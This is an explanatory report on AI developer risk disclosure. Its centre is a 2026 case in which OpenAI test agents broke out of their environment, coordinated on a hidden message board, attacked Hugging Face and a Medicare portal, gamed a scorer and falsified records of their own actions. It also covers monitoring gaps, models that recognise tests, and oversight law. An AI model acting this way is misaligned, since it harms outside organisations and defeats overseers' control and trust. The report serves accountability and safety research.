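A language model sorted the search results and looked for risks in the relevant passages, but a human reviewer decided which documents to include and checked every final classification. The researchers compared the model's work with human coding on 500 passages. Agreement between the model and a human on whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between two humans ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. The model therefore did at least as well as a second person, but people often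 disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections and got 16 replies to the 173 emails that were delivered.

Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks, as did an estimated 62 per cent of the top 1,000, plus or minus eight points. Companies didn't focus on the dangers that experts consider most severe. None of the top 100 acknowledged the risk that developers race each other at the expense of safety, and only four acknowledged that AI might acquire dangerous capabilities. Seventy-one described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk the measure was for.

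Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged more risks than other companies did. Eleven of the 13 in the top 100 acknowledged discrimination (85 per cent), but only two acknowledged misalignment (15 per cent). With so few companies, one more acknowledging misalignment would have raised that figure to 23 per cent.

There are two larger problems with applying the 15 per cent to frontier developers. The researchers sampled companies by stock-market value, which excluded those that were unlisted at the time, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic. They also left out model cards and similar documents about individual models, where a developer would be most likely to discuss misalignment. The finding therefore concerns what companies say in corporate documents, and doesn't show that 85 per cent of developers never mention misalignment anywhere. Someone who reads only a company's annual report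 and AI principles may still never learn that the company's own researchers worry about it.

### What OpenAI had published before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, published on 26 June 2026, rated the GPT-5.6 models "High" for hacking ability, one level below OpenAI's top rating of "Critical". It said the models had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. In separate tests on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 had, though OpenAI said this was still rare. Before the general release, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.6* that Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, had publicly said this behaviour was rather concerning. OpenAI's fuller *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July, repeated the preview's claims.

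By then, OpenAI's agents had already escaped from their test environment. (An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own.) OpenAI's technical report of 26 August on the incident gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened inside OpenAI | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note for other agents on a system that supplied software packages | – |
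| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this | – |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package system | OpenAI published the preview card |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the test, and the on-call team advised that it need not stop | – |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the package system offline for repairs | – |
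| 8 July | With tests running again, agents found another way out | – |
| 9 July | – | OpenAI published the full card |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and linked it to Hugging Face | – |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI said that its models were responsible |

OpenAI had published parts of the scenario. It reported in the preview card that the models were good at hacking and sometimes overstepped their instructions. Both cards open with a list of the most important things to know, but neither list includes the possibility that agents might break out of OpenAI's own tests and attack another company. The scenario OpenAI described there had a human attacker, who would need to complete a chain of steps despite safeguards meant to stop him. In July no human directed the attack,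 and OpenAI had switched off many of those safeguards for the test.

OpenAI also did not present such an attack as likely. Its statement that overstepping was rare in coding tasks was the closest thing to an estimate in those lists. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so even a low rate is little reassurance. If one agent in 1,000 oversteps, a company that launches 20,000 should expect about 20 to do so, and in these tests any agent that found a way out could tell the others.

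The card was incomplete, but it would be too harsh to call it false. It didn't cover the source of the greatest danger that month, a research model that customers couldn't use and OpenAI didn't intend to release. Most of the attack came from that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model on the card, played a smaller part, though its agents did copy some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

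It is unclear whether OpenAI knew enough to warn anyone. Some of its staff had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, and on 27 June responders had linked the board to a hacking test. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp what the messages between agents meant. If so, the people who wrote the cards may not have known either, and a duty to disclose what the company knew would have achieved little unless someone also had a duty to pass such warnings on. The attack also surprised one of the independent investigators, who wrote an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

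### What came out afterwards

OpenAI first disclosed the secret message board on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It published its full account three weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

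METR published its own investigation the same day with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

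METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked. Early reports had said they were searching for the test's answers. Many already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI later confirmed that its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

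Two other facts would have been useful to an outsider in June. First, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those were impossible. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Second, OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight.

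OpenAI mostly accepted the criticism. It called the attack a "warning shot", wrote that it should never have happened, and agreed that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. In its defence, it said that it has to test models without the usual safeguards to find out what they can do, and that no customer data was affected. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

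Outside organizations have checked some of this. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

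OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It did not ask METR to examine the earlier escapes during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs, so the claim about what OpenAI's leaders understood in early July depends on OpenAI's own account. The company could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note in the text. METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

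A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. METR has since also asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's repairs would fix it. That seems the right request. OpenAI has published its own answers to these questions, including evidence that one training run rewarded increasingly complex cheating, but METR's first investigation didn't cover them.

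### Models that recognise a test

A test result is useful if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and a model that can tell the difference may not. Suppose that a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. In the remaining tests it misbehaves once in 1,000 tries. The developer would then measure a rate of one in 10,000, and customers would experience ten times that. In general:

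*measured rate = share of tests the model fails to recognise × its rate of misbehaviour when it sees no test*

These numbers are invented, and the difficulty in practice is that nobody knows the share.

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for models that reason about how a developer trains or scores them in order to get a higher reward. Part of the full GPT-5.6 card covers this, and OpenAI had the outside evaluator Apollo Research test for deliberate underperformance. The July attack was also metagaming, but in that case the test made the agents behave worse: they cheated because they believed a scorer was watching. A test can therefore exaggerate the danger to customers as well as hide it. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test when given the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

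Agents may also tamper with the evidence. In July, agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor who relies on such transcripts would need a separate record to compare them with.

To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI takes past conversations between customers and an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write it instead. Automatic graders then count the bad answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns of conversation would break the company's policy on harassment. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, for which it knew the real rates, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. But it couldn't check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release, because it had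 since changed the method. Real conversations should look less like a test than invented ones, so the method is an improvement for testing ordinary use, but it can't recreate hundreds of agents working together for days.

### Developers that choose which tests to report

A developer usually decides which tests to run, which version of the model to use and which results to publish. Even if every published number is correct, the selection can mislead readers. For example, suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer runs five independent versions of the test, the chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A reader who sees only the pass would be far too confident that the model is safe.

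Developers can have honest reasons to change tests. OpenAI introduced harder tests of forbidden content because its models scored almost perfectly on the old ones, and it warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. But such changes also make it harder for readers to notice if a model has got worse.

OpenAI does publish unflattering results. On the harder tests, 71 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers complied with OpenAI's policy on gore, down from 80 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also published the results of all four versions of a test on medical questions "for completeness", though it recommends one as the most informative. Publishing every result is the best answer to a suspicion of selective reporting, but only the company knows whether it has done so. This is hard to check with the scorecards, because they rely on information that companies publish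 or choose to provide.

Some of the most important evidence comes from outside testing. OpenAI's staff made their late May observation during day-to-day work, so a system card that covered only planned tests could describe each one accurately and still omit that observation.

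## Who asks developers for more, and by what means?

In May 2026, OpenAI employees were the first to see the company's agents using the internet without permission. Employees often learn of a danger before outsiders do, but they usually have a duty of confidentiality and can lose their jobs for talking. Governments can sometimes demand answers, but they first have to know there is something to ask about.

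### Employees

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for staff who went public after those routes had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. In May, OpenAI had already removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to revoke their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

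Part of what the letter sought is now law in California. Since January 2026, the state's SB 53 has protected frontier developers' employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the gravest safety risks. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The law's protection does not cover reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

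In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. But Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing the three employees.

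Employees can also apply public pressure, as they did in July 2026 with another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. CNBC notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September after researchers had left his company and voiced fears about the technology. The timing doesn't prove they persuaded him.

### Legislators and investigators

Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. A senator can publicise what he learns, but a company can decline to answer him unless a committee issues a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony. The Senate also received written testimony on 30 September from Chris Painter, president of METR, one of the organisations that had investigated the incident.

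Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide probe into AI labs. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but it generally keeps them confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn very little unless the agency brings a case or publishes a report.

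State attorneys general also have power over OpenAI through the safety commitments they obtained when it restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that those commitments cover the decisions behind the Hugging Face attack, such as how to supervise a model of unknown ability and how soon to resume testing after a partial repair. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number is an allegation, but the court could check it against OpenAI's records.

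### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) places the breach between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

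OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after the Hugging Face attack led it to search its records of billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. It explained that a model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and it offered to brief the agency.

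Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

By these dates, OpenAI notified the Australian government 83 days after the breach. The company was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 before notifying the government. A duty to report known incidents could have removed most of the 29 days. It would have done little to shorten the first 54, which OpenAI could have reduced only by monitoring its agents more closely. The duty also would not have prevented the further delay inside the government unless it specified whom to tell.

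OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also thought staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to settle with their technical counterparts. OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures, and Kwon said it would support a mandatory one.

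Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it, but the best argument for a legal duty to disclose is that a less forthcoming company could have said nothing and reasonably expected to get away with it.

The committee got an apology, and OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. Kwon said that an alarm now sounds when a model in a test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New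 South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the committee it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case. The committee probably had no way to check either company's search.

On 23 November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

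### What outside evaluators could see and publish

Evaluators have mostly worked on terms that developers accepted voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Two months later, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

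Giving outside evaluators access to a model doesn't guarantee that the public will see their results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports the findings of government institutes and private evaluators in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw written reasoning (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Lawyers may need to check for trade secrets, but a communications team has no obvious reason to approve a safety finding. METR at least disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post.

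METR had wider access for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the danger of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had to approve any non-public evidence before it could appear in the public report. This arrangement got four competitors to take part, but readers of the public report can't know what a company held back.

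Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also test models too late. They have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, whereas the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm inside the company before customers use it. How dangerous it is also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which tests of the model alone won't reveal. Apollo, which hopes to do this work itself, concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

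### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but is employed by another organisation. Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman soon promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

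The difficult negotiations were about publication. Both developers sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that thieves could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, since people who already rely on the model would want to know at once.

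Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November:

| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Systems roughly equivalent to those that Anthropic's risk assessment teams use | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Findings that Anthropic approves |
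| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, over six weeks | Findings about released models only, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings after redaction |
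| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the September promises. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

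OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Most of the Hugging Face attack came from a model of this kind. If Transluce found another such case, the full findings would go to the board's safety committee but not to the public. Transluce does plan to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

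Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI. They will test whether training gives models a reason to undermine oversight, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. According to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal.

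The rules about employees matter because staff can tell an evaluator where to look. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a safety researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under these rules, an employee who had seen agents escape in May would probably hesitate to report it, especially after the October dismissals. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

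thezvi is glad that OpenAI has begun at all but objects that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to OpenAI's own footnote, which admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

Payment also affects an evaluator's independence. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, while the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against this kind of arrangement. Non-profits can avoid the problem if donors support them, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

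On 20 October and 5 November, METR published its reviews of the August risk report's sections on misalignment and automated research. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on weapons, so outsiders are examining all three of the report's subjects, although Anthropic's Trust did not request a review. METR and Redwood staff also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

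Giving evaluators wider access also makes them more attractive targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The White House accord adds deadlines to these private deals. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and said they would aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own auditors.

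### Insurers and large customers

An insurer can refuse to cover a company until it answers questions, which in theory gives the insurer more power than most others who ask developers for information. But it can also decline the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that adds such an exclusion has little reason to ask for a developer's test results. Anthropic has warned that catastrophes may be uninsurable, in which case insurers may ask the fewest questions about the harms that worry the public most.

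Large customers can require disclosure in their contracts. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain basic documents when they buy language models, including the seller's acceptable-use policy and a model or system card. Frontier developers mostly publish these already, so the requirement adds little. A hospital or a bank could usefully ask for more, such as prompt notice of a security breach or a plan for keeping the service running if the developer has to withdraw a model. But a contract protects only the parties that sign it, and an escaped agent may attack an organisation that never bought anything from the developer.

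### How the channels compare

| Channel | Legal force | Who receives the information | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' open letters | None | The public | California now protects some of the warnings that the 2024 letter described |
| Whistleblowing in California | Bans punishment of certain safety staff | State or federal authorities, or people inside the company | Protection that does not extend to talking to outside evaluators |
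| Senator Hawley's probe | Not binding without a subpoena | The senator, and the public if he publishes | Opened in September 2026 |
| FTC probe | Can compel documents | The FTC | Industry-wide probe opened |
| California's lawsuit | Court orders | The court, and partly the public | An allegation of 80 incidents |
| Australian parliamentary inquiry | Little hold over executives abroad | Parliament and the public | An apology and details of the breaches |
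| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | METR, then the public after redactions | Reviews of two sections of the August risk report |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Voluntary agreements | The evaluators, then the public after redactions | Pilots announced in November 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors and board committees | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Insurers | Conditions of cover | The insurer | Optional exclusions for generative AI |
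| Large customers | Contract | The customer | Mostly documents that developers already publish |

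## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Developers began publishing most of their risk documents voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some of them, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The California Legislature justified its requirements in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on the grounds that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, although the major ones already had safety frameworks. Companies that sell shares to the public have further duties under securities law.

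### Which developers the laws cover

All four regimes use computing power to determine which models they cover. In the three American states, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but none of the state laws. The EU's detailed safety rules were drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them.

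Only a handful of models exceed the American threshold today, but analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm adds that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever its offices are. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

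Most of the American duties fall on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could fail to report an incident without facing a civil penalty.

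### What the states count as a catastrophe

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
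- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The damage must come from a "single incident." If a model helped thousands of unconnected thieves steal $2 billion in total, that would probably not count, because no one theft would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage either, so the laws don't address whether a developer could survive a disaster financially.

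Developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

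The first kind is much narrower than it looks. In the earlier example of weight theft, a developer that discovered the copying on the first day would not have to report it under this definition, because nobody had been hurt yet. The developer would have to report it only after an injury, when a warning could no longer prevent that injury. California's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that includes thefts causing loss of property, but that definition only affects which employees the law protects.

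The third kind also requires a physical injury, so under that heading OpenAI would not have had to report the 80 incidents alleged in California's lawsuit unless someone had been hurt.

Whether the Hugging Face attack would be reportable depends on the fourth kind. Some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, which looks like deception to get around monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, or that the attack didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A regulator would have a reasonable case that the attack was reportable, but the law's wording doesn't settle it. The case is weaker for the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, because the known facts involve a break-in to someone else's computer, not deception of OpenAI.

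If the Medicare breach had been reportable, and California's 15-day deadline had run from 12 August 2026, when OpenAI's security team had documented it, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August. That was two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the organisation that its model attacked, though an ordinary data-breach law might.

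### The European Union

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act says little about how to do this. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily. Companies that sign can prove more easily that they comply, while others have to find their own way to do so.

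Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory identifies its model's systemic risks and then develops scenarios for each one. It analyses them with evidence from tests and other sources, estimates the risk and compares it with criteria for how much risk it will accept. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the process includes both the scenarios and the criteria. For example, a developer assessing hacking risks might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to shut down a regional power grid. The developer would then estimate how much easier the model makes the attack and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it has already written down.

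The range of risks is wider than in the American laws. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of a document a developer could write, covers threats to public health, fundamental rights and society, among others. It mentions freedom of expression and the concentration of power, but California's law would cover neither without mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. However, the developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

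Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory sends a Model Report with the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, the provider must be able to show why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, given its safeguards. This is closer to a safety case than anything the American states require, because the company has to justify the risks as well as report its test results.

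The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive details. METR's example likewise provides for summaries "as necessary". A hospital looking for a developer's assessment of an attack on hospitals might therefore find only a general description, if anything.

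The Code's incident reporting rules are stricter than the American laws in one important respect. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was injured. They have five days to make a first report of such a breach to the AI Office. For other incidents, the deadline ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for new models and begins on 2 August 2027 for existing ones (Hill 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

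CSET thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Its written requirements do, since few developers publish anything like a full argument that their risks are acceptable. But their effect depends heavily on the AI Office, because hardly anyone else can read a full Model Report and object to a scenario that is too easy.

### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks from models used internally. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

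The company must also comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This makes previously voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to less. A developer could write a modest framework for California and keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate voluntary policy, which the attorney general presumably could not enforce.

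When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Every report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that didn't use outside evaluators can report that it used none. A system card that contains the same information can serve as the report.

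Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. The law therefore requires no transparency report for a model that only the company's own staff use. Instead, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify in writing.

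SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries from public-records requests and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, lawmakers and other agencies, but the law gives no similar permission for the summaries. From 2027, the office must also produce an annual report on incidents, without naming the companies, but it doesn't have to report what it learns about internal use.

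SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't appoint anyone to check those reasons against the unredacted version.

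The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $300 million. A $1 million penalty would be less than 0.001 per cent of the cash Anthropic held in June 2026. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit can embarrass a company or force it to produce documents. But the penalty alone is unlikely to persuade a developer to disclose something it badly wants to hide.

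### New York and Illinois

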